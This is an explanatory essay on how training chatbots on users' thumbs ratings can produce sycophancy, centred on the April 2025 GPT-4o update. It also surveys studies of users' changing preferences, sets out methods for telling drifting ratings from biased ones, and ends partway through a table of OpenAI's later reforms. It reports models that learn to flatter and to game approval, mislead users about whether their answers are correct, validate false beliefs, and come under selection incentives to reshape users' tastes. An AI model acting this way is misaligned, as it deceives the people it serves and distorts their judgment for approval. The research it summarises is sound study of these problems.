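These methods suit questions where the developer knows the right answer or can write a neutral version of the prompt. Users often give thumbs ratings in conversations where the developer can do neither. If the café owner has told the chatbot about her childhood dream, the developer can't write a neutral version of her question, because the dream is part of what she is asking about.

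### Do the results hold for larger models and real users?

Williams and colleagues repeated their experiments on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network (Llama-3-8B has 8 billion). Harmful behaviour increased substantially in all three Gemma models. The team had tuned its training less carefully for these models and regards the results as a lower bound.

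Meta's experiment trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on real users' heart reactions, though it used one fixed set of reactions instead of collecting new ones each round. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues found that the heart reward mostly rose with helpfulness and conflicted with safety. Their main tests measured hearts, helpfulness and safety rather than sycophancy, so the experiment confirms that real users' approval can change a large model's manner but does not show that it makes the model agree with falsehoods.

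Greater size may reduce sycophancy in some ways and increase it in others. A larger model knows more, so it may seldom endorse a false statement of fact, which leaves training little to amplify. Its knowledge helps less on personal questions, where several answers are defensible and the model will sometimes give the flattering one. A more capable model should also be better at working out what a particular user wants to hear.

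The simulated raters are a bigger weakness than the model's size. They were explicitly instructed to want approval, dislike errors or prefer their own ideology, so the experiments show what happens if such users exist, not how common they are. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough to produce these effects. They cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made a model better at misleading real people about whether its answers were correct.

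*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of Anthropic's Claude tended to give favourable thumbs ratings to conversations that a classifier had marked as potentially disempowering. The paper warned against training preference models on such ratings without accounting for this tendency.

### Did the ratings themselves change?

In the main experiments, the model playing the user followed the same instructions in every round, so the same reply to the same person would have earned the same rating at the end of training as at the start. Everything the chatbot learned came from exploiting tastes that the researchers had fixed in advance.

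Earlier work used "feedback tampering" for systems that manipulate users into giving better feedback. Williams and colleagues preferred "feedback gaming" because they thought "tampering" better suited deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in a person's preferences or values. Such changes would make the feedback signal drift, whereas gaming exploits a bias in the signal.

The advice setting comes closest to drift. The chatbot's first reply affects whether the user takes the risk, the outcome affects the user's mood, and the mood affects the next rating. The same second reply can therefore get a different rating depending on what the chatbot wrote earlier, which is a small auto-induced shift. The model learned to exploit this effect during training, although the researchers had made it possible by having every risky choice turn out well.

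Training could reward the model for putting a user in a good mood because the team averaged the ratings over a conversation and gave the whole conversation one label. The first reply therefore got credit for the good mood it had led to. If a company instead credits each click only to the answer it appears on, training cannot reward a reply for changing what the user will like next month. Flattery that earns an immediate thumbs-up could still change the user's preferences as a side effect.

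The team also tried conversations of up to ten turns, which might have revealed slower influence, but training became unstable and harm was not much greater than with one or two turns. Even ten turns is short compared with months of using ChatGPT. No simulated user returned for a second conversation, so none could carry over a taste acquired in the first.

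## Had ChatGPT changed the users whose ratings trained it?

ChatGPT's users came back for more conversations, unlike the simulated users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, who each had only one. By April 2025, some people had been using ChatGPT for 29 months. If earlier versions had led them to like praise, the ratings used to train HH reflected a preference that ChatGPT had helped to create.

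Nobody has published data on whether ChatGPT had changed what a given person would reward with a thumbs-up. The public evidence supports the weaker claim that people were using ChatGPT differently. According to OpenAI, they had begun to ask it more personal questions, and people rate agreement differently when the question is personal. Studies that follow people for several weeks suggest that a chatbot can change some of their preferences, but none of them measured thumbs ratings over time.

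### How a model can alter later ratings

A released model can affect the ratings its developer collects later by changing who rates, what they ask, what they expect or which answers they see.

People who enjoy a chatbot's manner tend to keep using it, and some of the others leave. Suppose 80% of the users who like praise approve of a gushing answer, compared with 40% of those who don't, and the two groups are the same size. Overall approval is 60%. If half of the people who dislike praise leave, approval rises to 67%, although nobody has changed their mind. Krueger and colleagues described the same effect in a news outlet whose inflammatory stories attract readers with extreme views and drive away moderate ones. The outlet's developers could then think the recommendation system was improving.

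The questions users ask can change too. People who get a warm response to a remark about their marriage may tell the chatbot more about it. People seem to favour agreeable answers most when they are defending their own conduct, as in the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied. Suppose users prefer the more agreeable of two answers 52% of the time on practical questions and 65% on personal ones. If personal questions grow from 5% to 25% of the total, the overall preference rises from about 53% to 55%.

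Users' expectations can shift, as the diners' tastes did in the restaurant example. Someone who has been told for months that every question they ask is excellent may give a thumbs-down to a plain answer they would once have liked. People usually mean this kind of change when they ask whether ChatGPT altered its users.

Finally, users can rate only the answers a model writes. If GPT-4o opened every reply to the café owner with a compliment, her clicks couldn't show how she would have received the same advice without one, and a reward model trained on them would have to extrapolate. A model's answers can also lead to ratings that discourage flattery. HH praised users more extravagantly than earlier versions had, so OpenAI may have received its first large batch of thumbs-down clicks on extreme praise from HH's users.

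All four changes count as auto-induced distributional shift if the model's own answers caused them. Here $x$ stands for the user, the prompt and the answer, and $y$ for the click. Changes in who rates, what they ask and which answers they see alter $P(x)$, the mix of situations in the data. Changes in what users expect alter $P(y \mid x)$, the chance of a thumbs-up in a given situation. Krueger and colleagues use the standard names, covariate shift for a change in $P(x)$ and concept shift for a change in $P(y \mid x)$.

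A developer may not be able to tell whether users have come to like praise more or users who dislike it have left, because a reward model normally works only from the conversation. Either change raises the share of thumbs-up ratings that the same flattering reply receives.

### Whose ratings trained HH?

OpenAI finished training HH before a small number of people used it in the A/B test. The public release came after that and lasted about four days. HH therefore cannot have changed the users whose ratings trained it, and any feedback loop must have run through earlier versions.

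OpenAI has not said what period its thumbs data covered. The March model, GG, had been out for four weeks when HH appeared, and some of that time must have gone into training and testing HH, so GG's ratings could cover a few weeks at most. Any older ratings would be of the January model or its predecessors. Many of the people who gave ratings had learned what a chatbot sounds like from ChatGPT's first versions in 2022 and 2023.

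Changes in users' habits are a poor explanation for the sudden jump in flattery. HH was noticeably more flattering than GG, but ChatGPT's users in April were nearly the same people as in March, with nearly the same habits. If OpenAI had given thumbs ratings little weight before HH, adding them as a new reward signal could have brought in a year of gradual change all at once. But according to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI was already training on users' side-by-side comparisons, so much of that change would have reached the earlier models too.

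The rollback restored the March model, but people who had come to enjoy HH's manner kept that preference, and their clicks stayed in OpenAI's logs. At a hypothetical half a million ratings a week, four days would yield nearly 300,000. In its post of 2 May, OpenAI did not say what it would do with the ratings collected on HH. It could remove them by date, but if the March model and its predecessors had also shaped people's tastes, no single date would separate reliable ratings from unreliable ones.

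Four days was probably too short for HH to change many people's habits, so the more serious possibility is that earlier versions had changed them over months.

### Two hints from OpenAI

OpenAI's first explanation mentioned how users' interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". This could mean that people change as they use the chatbot, or that a person's opinion of a single answer changes, as the café owner's would once she saw her first month's accounts. The second reading fits better with OpenAI's admission about short-term feedback. In that case, the company was describing a bias caused by ratings that come too early, rather than a drift in the users themselves.

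OpenAI wrote more clearly about change in its post of 2 May, saying that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much even a year earlier, and that "AI and society have co-evolved". This describes a change in what users ask, which gives some support to the idea that the mix of rated conversations had shifted towards subjects on which people like agreement.

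OpenAI published no figures with either remark and did not establish that ChatGPT had caused the growth in personal use. New users may have had different needs, and people may have heard from friends that chatbots give useful advice. Some users may have returned with personal questions because the earlier advice was good, in which case the model would have changed its own training data without harming anyone.

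### How habits could make each update more flattering

An invented model shows why a single update reveals so little. Suppose that a number measures how agreeable a chatbot is, and that both the current version and its users' habits stand at 1.0. Users rate an answer highest when it is 0.2 more agreeable than they are used to, and each update gives them exactly that. If $h_n$ is the users' habit after update $n$ and $m_{n+1}$ is the agreeableness of the next model, then

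$$m_{n+1} = h_n + 0.2, \qquad h_{n+1} = h_n + k\,(m_{n+1} - h_n)$$

where $k$ is how far habits move towards each new model. If $k$ is 0, habits never change and the ratings are only biased. If $k$ is 0.5, habits move halfway each time, so they rise by 0.1 with every update and the model rises with them.

| | First update | Second update | Third update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habits stay fixed | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
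| Habits move halfway to each new model | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Users always want 1.4, and each update closes half the gap | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.35 |

The first update gives 1.2 in every case, so we cannot tell from the jump to HH alone whether habits had moved. In the last row, habits never change and training only slowly reaches what users wanted from the start. That row still matches the moving-habits row for the first two updates and differs by only 0.05 at the third, too little for any existing measure of flattery to detect reliably.

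If habits move, a rollback does not remove the pressure towards agreeableness. Suppose the developer withdraws the third model after four days, when habits have moved only a tenth of the way towards it, to 1.22 instead of 1.3. If the developer immediately trained a new model the same way on fresh ratings, that model would score 1.42, slightly more agreeable than the one it withdrew. With fixed habits, the new model would score 1.2.

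The invented model puts no limit on flattery, which is unrealistic because praise eventually becomes ridiculous. It also assumes that flattery makes people want more of it. They may instead get tired of it, as some of ChatGPT's users evidently did, in which case $k$ would be negative and each update would be less flattering than the last. If people do come to want more, their ratings of an unchanging chatbot should gradually fall. Researchers can look for this decline by following people for several weeks.

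### Four weeks with GPT-4o

OpenAI ran one such trial with the MIT Media Lab out of concern about voice mode, which let people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that outside testers had thanked the voice version more often than usual and told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, recruited 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined three forms of chatbot (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or anything the participant liked). The trial took place in autumn 2024, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, so it may have overlapped with OpenAI's collection of HH's ratings.

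People who chatted longer each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and on problematic use of the chatbot. The association was strongest for emotional dependence. These comparisons adjusted for each person's starting scores, but participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum. Loneliness or dependence may have led people to chat longer, so the trial does not show that extra use caused the harm.

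Across all groups, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, close to the required minimum, and varied little over the four weeks. Participants showed no sign of wanting more and more of the chatbot, although a daily assignment is a poor test of what they would do on their own.

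In an exploratory analysis, people who had used companion chatbots such as those on Character.ai before the trial were more dependent on ChatGPT at its end than people who had not. Fang and colleagues suggested that they had carried over an existing pattern of use. If so, some of the habits reflected in ChatGPT's ratings may have come from other companies' products.

Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. For the question of changing tastes, the larger problem is that its questionnaires covered loneliness, socialising and dependence. They cannot show whether participants would have been more likely to give a flattering answer a thumbs-up in the fourth week than in the first.

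### Do people come to prefer a chatbot?

A later paper, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), directly measured whether people would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. It analysed a 28-day study with OpenAI that is almost certainly the same trial, since it also had 981 participants, daily five-minute chats and the same three kinds of conversation. Preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal.

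This is compatible with the trial's finding that personal conversations, at average levels of use, led to slightly less emotional dependence than open-ended ones, because dependence there meant feeling distress without the chatbot and a need for it. A person can come to prefer a chatbot for talking about a divorce without being upset when it is unavailable.

Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments that provide stronger evidence of causation. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of their choice. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The analysis covered 944 people who had shared an experience, 529 of them with an AI.

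Only participants who had chosen the AI rated its support higher than a human's. But talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one in future, even if they had originally asked for a human. A short conversation can therefore change who comes back and what they discuss. It might also raise approval, since people who choose an AI rate it more highly, but the experiments did not follow anyone into a second conversation.

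The chatbots in these experiments had instructions to be supportive and empathetic, and the researchers did not compare them with a less agreeable version. The results therefore show that people can come to prefer a kind of partner, but not that their appetite for flattery grows. The protests when OpenAI later removed GPT-4o are similarly ambiguous, because users could be attached to it for many reasons.

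### Three weeks of flattery

The closest published test of changing expectations is a randomized study of 1,364 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. For three weeks, participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group used no chatbot. The chatbots had the same instructions on tone and format but responded differently to people's views.

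The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, so they could not adapt to a user from one conversation to the next. Participants still felt more understood by the sycophantic and neutral chatbots as the weeks passed, and the increase was steeper with the sycophantic one. The users, or the way they talked to the chatbots, had probably changed. No other measure taken after each conversation rose. How good people felt and how certain they were of their views stayed flat or declined slightly.

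This is mixed evidence for the habit model. If people had quickly become used to flattery and wanted more, the sycophantic chatbot should have come to seem less understanding, but it came to seem more so. The slight declines on other measures fit the model better, but they might reflect boredom with a repetitive study. Three weeks may also be too short to test the model, and about ten conversations is far fewer than a daily ChatGPT user has in a month.

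The study found more change in how people saw their friends and family. On a seven-point scale, users of the neutral chatbot felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. For users of the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points. They spent no less time with other people, but they were less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 against 5.70 in the neutral group. The narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

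The researchers concluded that being easily understood by a chatbot can lead people to expect more of human company. People might then expect more of the next chatbot too, as the habit model describes. Nobody in the three-week study switched to a less flattering chatbot, so the researchers could not see whether plain answers had started to seem worse.

### A year of rated conversations

Anthropic has published the most direct study of how thumbs data change over time, though it covers the company's own chatbot, Claude. For *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers and two collaborators used language models to search conversations for what they called disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads a user to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that are not really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

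Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which Claude could severely distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025. The usual mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which Claude confirmed a suspicion and the user built on the confirmation. In most of these patterns, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. This feedback loop occurs within a single conversation and needs no retraining.

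The researchers studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

Users tended to approve of such conversations but rated some harmful ones lower. When they had acted on Claude's advice in ways that went against their values, they often expressed regret and gave thumbs-up less often than average. When they had adopted a false belief, they gave thumbs-up more often than average, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Ratings can therefore reflect harms that users notice but still favor conversations whose harms they miss.

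The researchers could not explain the rise, and their possible explanations cover most of the ways a model can alter its ratings. Rated conversations included more high-risk subjects, such as relationships, over the year. This cannot be the whole cause, because the share of worrying conversations also grew within those subjects. More vulnerable users may have begun leaving ratings. People may also have become more comfortable confiding in Claude as they got used to it. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, which would be odd if the new models were the only cause.

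Better models could even have produced the trend by making fewer mistakes. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, and 400 of the ratings are complaints about simple errors while 60 are for worrying conversations. If a better model eliminates 300 of the complaints, the worrying share rises from 6% to 8.6%, even though the number of worrying conversations hasn't changed.

The study shows that the content of rated conversations can change considerably within a year. But it compared approval rates using data pooled from the whole period, so it cannot show whether users had become more likely to approve of the same kind of conversation. It also examined each conversation separately and did not follow individual users. The sharp rise came after April 2025 and concerned a different chatbot, so it is weak evidence about HH.

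Researchers outside the companies have had little chance to do better. Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups run their own studies, each on roughly 250,000 Claude conversations, through a tool that hides the conversations themselves. All the conversations came from April and May 2026, too short a period to show how users change.

### Would training reward a model for changing its users?

Even if ChatGPT had changed its users, training may not have rewarded it for doing so. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve the system's score. A present incentive is "revealed" if the training method would teach the system that behaviour given enough time and capacity, and "hidden" if it would not. A chatbot might get more thumbs-up next year by making people fond of praise now, but training encourages this only if next year's ratings can affect what the model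 learns.

OpenAI's training of HH almost certainly could not have rewarded it for giving users a lasting taste for praise. Whichever training method OpenAI used, the ratings were already in its logs, and no user was reacting to HH's own answers. Krueger and colleagues mention such offline training as a common way to hide this kind of incentive.

Hiding a system's incentive to change people's preferences doesn't prevent it from changing them. Krueger and colleagues note that a system with no incentive to change preferences also has no incentive to protect them, and may still change them incidentally. The effect on the café owner would be the same as if the system had tried to change her.

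The incentive can come back when developers choose between whole models. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner chooses at each step whether to cooperate. Cooperating loses the learner half a point immediately and earns it one point at the next step. The researchers trained the learner to maximize only its reward at the current step, so it should have learned never to cooperate. With ordinary training, it almost never cooperated.

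Then they added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners now often cooperated, although the rewards for each step hadn't changed, because selection favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier choices. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent selection.

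They also built a simulated news site in which showing a reader a type of article always increased the reader's interest in it. Adding selection improved the recommendation system's accuracy sooner and made readers' interests change faster and further. The simulated readers were designed to change, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily real people change. It shows that selection can strengthen an effect that would be weak under ordinary training.

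OpenAI's choice of HH was somewhat similar because it rested partly on how often test users came back. If one candidate had made its test users fonder of its manner, they would have returned more often and it would have looked better, even though no single answer had earned credit for the change. The A/B test could have revealed an incentive to change users that the candidate's training would have hidden.

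The effect was probably small in April. Population-based training selects repeatedly, while OpenAI released only a few major updates a year. The A/B test would also have had to run long enough for users to form habits. Most of the difference in return rates could have come from users who liked HH from the first day.

Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, in which learners keep swapping environments so that none benefits from the changes it has made. For a chatbot, this would mean moving test users between candidate versions every day. If one version made its users more eager for praise, the other versions would then get some of the advantage. Context swapping greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well on the simulated news site.

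## How could a developer tell drifting ratings from biased ones?

Suppose that over a year the share of rated ChatGPT answers with a thumbs-up rises from 60% to 66%. The model may have learned to write what users already liked, or users may have come to like what the model writes. A developer can't tell which from ratings of live answers alone, because both the answers and the people rating them have changed. The developer has to keep either the answers or the raters fixed and see whether approval still changes.

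Internet companies have run tests of this sort for more than a decade, mostly to learn how people's response to advertising or software shifts over time. Chatbot developers have enough traffic to do the same, but none appears to have published such a test of its thumbs ratings.

### Rating the same answers every quarter

The simplest test is to show a fixed set of stored answers to a new random sample of users each quarter. The answers can't change, so any lasting change in their approval rate comes from the people rating them. If users still approve of the stored answers at 60% while approval of live answers climbs to 66%, the model has come to fit users who have not changed. That would be evidence against drift, but the ratings could still be biased.

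The stored set should contain flattering and candid versions of the same advice. One reply might tell the café owner that her price is too low, and another might say the same after two sentences praising her vision. If approval of the flattering versions rises from 60% to 65% and approval of the candid ones falls from 60% to 55%, the users' standard has changed. Average approval across both versions would still be 60%, so a developer who tracked only the average would miss the change.

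Stored answers also age. A reply from 2024 may seem clumsy in 2026 because readers have since seen better ones, which would lower approval of both versions. The gap between them is a safer measure because age should affect both about equally.

Some people will change their minds for no lasting reason. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of these choices twice in every session, shuffling the layout so that participants would not recognise them. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, within about two weeks, changed their answer to the same question roughly 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. A developer should therefore look at the net change in ratings. If a tenth of raters switch between quarters, half in each direction, a 60%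 approval rate stays at 60%.

People who rate a stored answer are reading someone else's conversation, and Schulman guessed that flattery works best on the person who wrote the prompt. The developer could avoid this problem by keeping an old version of the model and having it answer, say, one in a hundred live prompts for a year, so that users rate replies to their own questions. But those questions might become more personal over the year, which could change approval even if users' standards stayed the same.

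In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults each talk to one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B every weekday for four weeks. The versions, which did not change during the trial, ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. People rated the two about equally helpful throughout.

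The ratings in this trial drifted within four weeks although the chatbots stayed the same, but warmth is not the same as flattery. People may have got used to whichever chatbot they had, as the habit model assumes, or the novelty may have worn off. Asking them to rate a set of stored answers would have helped to tell these explanations apart. In the warm group, people who had adapted to warmth would mark plain answers down, and people who were tired of it would mark them up.

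### Keeping some users on an older model

Ratings of stored answers can show that users' standard has moved, but not why. Friends, news stories and rival chatbots may all have changed what people expect. To measure the effect of its own models, a developer can keep a random group of users on the old model while everyone else gets the updates. After a year, both groups rate the stored flattering answers. If the group on the old model is still at 60% and the group on the new ones has reached 65%, exposure to the new models accounts for 5 points. If the first group has risen to 63%, exposure accounts for only 2 points, and the other 3 come from something that affected both groups.

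The table gives four possible results after a year in which approval of live answers rose from 60% to 66%. Every kind of stored answer started at 60% approval.

| Flattering answers, users on new models | Candid answers, users on new models | Flattering answers, users on old model | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | The model has come to fit unchanged users |
| 65% | 55% | 60% | The new models have moved the users' standard |
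| 65% | 55% | 65% | Something other than the new models has moved it |
| 65% | 65% | 65% | People have become more generous raters |

The group on the old model is still influenced by ChatGPT. If the old model flatters too, as users complained that the March version did, the comparison measures only the effect of the extra flattery. Some people will also leave if their version falls behind, and those who stay are no longer a random sample. Researchers can get a larger contrast by taking the product away. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a randomised study in which people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US elections became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. People without a chatbot have no live answers to rate, but they could still rate stored ones.

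Google had a similar problem with search advertising. Its engineers wanted to know whether certain adverts made people less inclined to click on adverts in future, which they called ads blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why a long A/B test was not enough. Seasons and system changes altered the immediate effect of the adverts, often by more than the slow change in users that the team was looking for. The team found it basically impossible to correct for this with a statistical model, so they ended the test by giving both groups identical treatment. Any remaining difference then had to come from what the groups had seen before.

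A chatbot developer could test for drift by giving two groups different models for three months and then the same model for a week. If one group rated flattering answers higher in that week, its earlier model would be the likely reason.

The result arrives only after the test has ended, so Google added a second design. Each day it drew a fresh random group from people who normally got the old treatment and gave them the new one. Suppose a chatbot's new model gets 66% approval from its regular users and 62% from people who try it for a single day. If the old model still gets 60% from its own users, 2 points of the 6-point gain come from answers that unchanged users like better, and 4 come from changes in the users. Everyone in this design rates replies to their own prompts, which isn't possible with stored answers. However, one-day users may like or dislike the new model just because it is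 new.

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the advertising system, and after each one users' willingness to click moved quickly at first and then levelled off. The habit model produces a similar curve when the chatbot stays fixed. Based on such results, Google cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, although a short A/B test might have favoured showing more.

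Microsoft used a less resource-intensive method called difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time. In *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues applied it to many of the company's experiments. It can detect novelty effects, when interest in a new feature fades, and primacy effects, when use grows as people adopt it. Because the method is observational, it depends on the assumption that the groups would otherwise have changed in parallel.

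### Comparing new users with long-standing ones

A developer that didn't keep any users on an old model can still show the same stored answers to new and long-standing users in the same week, so seasons and news affect both groups alike. If long-standing users approve of the flattering versions 67% of the time and newcomers 60% of the time, long use may have changed people's tastes, or people who dislike praise may have left.

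Long-standing users' early ratings could help. Suppose these users now approve of flattering answers 67% of the time. If they approved of similar answers at the same rate in their first month, they liked praise from the start. If the rate was 60% then, they have changed, though ChatGPT may not be the cause. Most people click too rarely for a company to follow them individually, so it would have to pool the ratings of everyone who joined at about the same time and stayed.

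Inviting the same people back can leave a small sample. In a study by Keswani and colleagues, only 132 of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions. Newcomers are also a worse baseline than they used to be, since many of them have probably used another company's chatbot.

### Asking again later

A developer can measure how much of the bias comes from judging too early by asking users about the same answer again a week or a month later. Suppose users approve of advice on personal matters 66% of the time at once and 54% a month later. The 12-point gap is a bias. If the developer repeats the comparison a year later and the gap is still 12 points, quick ratings are as misleading as before. If the gap has grown to 18 points, quick ratings have become a worse guide to what people think on reflection, which is a form of drift.

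Recommender systems, which choose what people see on video and social media sites, have the same difficulty with clicks. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, note that YouTube explored training its system to account for longer periods, partly to avoid clickbait, which attracts clicks but reduces trust over time. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) suggests that platforms ask users for their preferences, run surveys, or predict what users would answer. Prediction would be useful for chatbots, because few people will fill in a survey about a reply they read last month.

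Delay also helps show whether a change in preference lasts. Shi and colleagues worried that their participants had become more willing to talk to an AI only because they had just done so, and ran the 28-day study partly to check this.

Late ratings have weaknesses too. People forget what the chatbot told them, and a user's café may fail for reasons unrelated to the advice. Someone who still believes a falsehood a month later will also still approve of the answer that confirmed it. *Who's in Charge?* found that most users who had acted on false beliefs confirmed by Claude still held those beliefs and expressed no regret, so a follow-up question would count them as satisfied.

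### Bringing in experts

The other tests compare users' ratings with each other, but expert judgments of the same stored answers provide an outside standard. Suppose a panel of accountants approves of the candid advice to café owners 80% of the time and the flattering version 40%, while users approve of both 60% of the time. By the experts' standard, the users are biased towards flattery. If the experts' figures stay the same over the next year while users' approval of the flattering version rises to 65%, the users' ratings have also drifted.

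This works only if the experts have not drifted themselves, which they might, since they use chatbots too. Written criteria would help to detect changes in the panel, as long as the developer doesn't rewrite them halfway through, and so would slipping in old answers for the experts to rate again. Experts are most useful on questions whose answers they know and the user doesn't. If the user asks about a quarrel between friends, the experts may disagree as much as anyone else, and the panel's average would then reflect the views of whoever the company hired.

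### How many ratings would it take?

A common rule of thumb for the number of ratings needed in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the approval rate and $d$ the difference to be detected. This gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. Detecting a 2-point gap near 60% takes about 9,600 ratings per group, and a 5-point gap about 1,500. With two kinds of stored answer and two groups of users, a developer looking for 2-point gaps would need about 38,400 ratings a quarter. That is few for a service with hundreds of millions of users, though the company would have to ask for them rather than wait for clicks.

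Slow drift is harder to find. Detecting a change of half a point per quarter by comparing consecutive quarters would take more than 150,000 ratings per group. Comparing each quarter with the first is better, because the change adds up to 2 points after a year. Frequent testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. Eight independent comparisons a year, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, give about a one-in-three chance of at least one.

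The rule assumes that ratings are independent, so twenty ratings from one person provide less information than twenty from different people. Asking the same people twice is more efficient. If a tenth of them change their answer between the two ratings, about 2,000 people would be enough to detect a net shift of 2 points, provided they come back and don't remember what they clicked.

As an inexpensive first check, a developer could also keep a reward model trained on last year's ratings and test whether it predicts this year's less accurately. Keswani and colleagues found that such prediction errors grew over time for participants with unstable judgments. New kinds of prompts and answers can also cause errors, so a drop in accuracy would be a reason to run the stored-answer test, not proof of drift.

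### Whose standard counts?

Even if every test shows that a year of new models has made users like flattering answers more and candid ones less, the developer still has to choose which ratings to train on. It could use last year's, which reflect what users wanted before the change, or this year's, which reflect what they want now.

Carroll and colleagues put this problem in mathematical form. Reinforcement learning normally uses one fixed reward function. In their version, the function $R_\theta$ depends on the person's state of mind $\theta$, which the AI's actions can change. The same person can then score the same action differently before and after the change, and a developer can add up the scores over $H$ steps in several ways:

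$$\text{initial: } \sum_t R_{\theta_0} \qquad \text{real-time: } \sum_t R_{\theta_t} \qquad \text{final: } \sum_t R_{\theta_H}$$

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He scores this at −100 the first time, but it turns him into a believer, and from then on he scores it at +100. Converting Bob is worthwhile from the third step under the real-time sum, from the first step under the final sum, and never under the initial sum. Carroll and colleagues think that standard training on human feedback comes closest to the final sum, because people judge an answer after it has had its effect on them, as users do when they click a thumb.

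For a chatbot, using the initial sum would mean training permanently on the first year's ratings. This looks like the safest option, but it would also hold back changes people are glad of, such as learning to distrust confident answers. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Retraining on fresh ratings doesn't necessarily prevent it, because someone who has already changed may ask to stay that way.

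They compared eight ways of choosing and found that each one either could reward unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical. The most cautious, which they proposed, accepts a system only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as having no system. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes this test. A chatbot developer could imitate this by training only on pairs of answers where users of the old model and users of the new ones prefer the same answer. In the second row of the table, the two groups disagree about flattery, so their ratings would not push the model either way, and the developer would have to find other guidance on flattery.

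The math can't show which version of Bob is right. If the AI had instead talked him into exercise he hated at first and later loved, the numbers could be identical, and most people would approve. Tests for drift have the same limit, since users' approval of confident answers would also change if they had learned to spot mistakes.

Kanwal and Tran reply that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, and that the cautious rule would often recommend doing nothing. They would let a system pursue a person's well-being within limits on how far it may shift beliefs and preferences, and on how much it may put short-term wants in conflict with longer-term values. The person must also endorse the outcome in hindsight, which resembles asking for ratings again months later. Bob is a difficult case for that last condition because he is content once converted. His protection would depend on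 the other limits, and someone has to decide how strict those are.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the choice between a user's earlier and later selves. It proposes that a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which include respecting a person's values and letting those values change through reflection, without manipulation. Developers would then use ratings as evidence of whether the assistant does this, not as a target to maximise. Contractors who judge whether an answer is truthful give fairly direct evidence. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence because the user may just have enjoyed the answer.

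A developer who accepted this would trust the expert panel over user ratings, and would treat growing approval of flattery as a fault in the ratings even if users were happy. The paper leaves it to society to decide what a good assistant does, but for now the company that sells the chatbot writes the standard and hires the experts who apply it.

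## What did OpenAI change, and does it still train on user ratings?

OpenAI promised reforms in both of its posts about the April update. It has since tested its models for sycophancy and trained them to avoid it, and in outside tests, newer ChatGPT models have validated users less than GPT-4o did. But OpenAI has not said it stopped training on users' ratings, and several later documents suggest that it still does.

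### What became of the promises?

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's release notes and its system cards, the reports on safety testing that it publishes with new models.

| Promise of April or May 2025 | Later record |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | The card for GPT-5 reports sycophancy scores, and later cards add tests of emotional reliance |
| Let behaviour problems block a launch | GPT-6 Astra had to pass blocking tests, though not ones designed around flattery |
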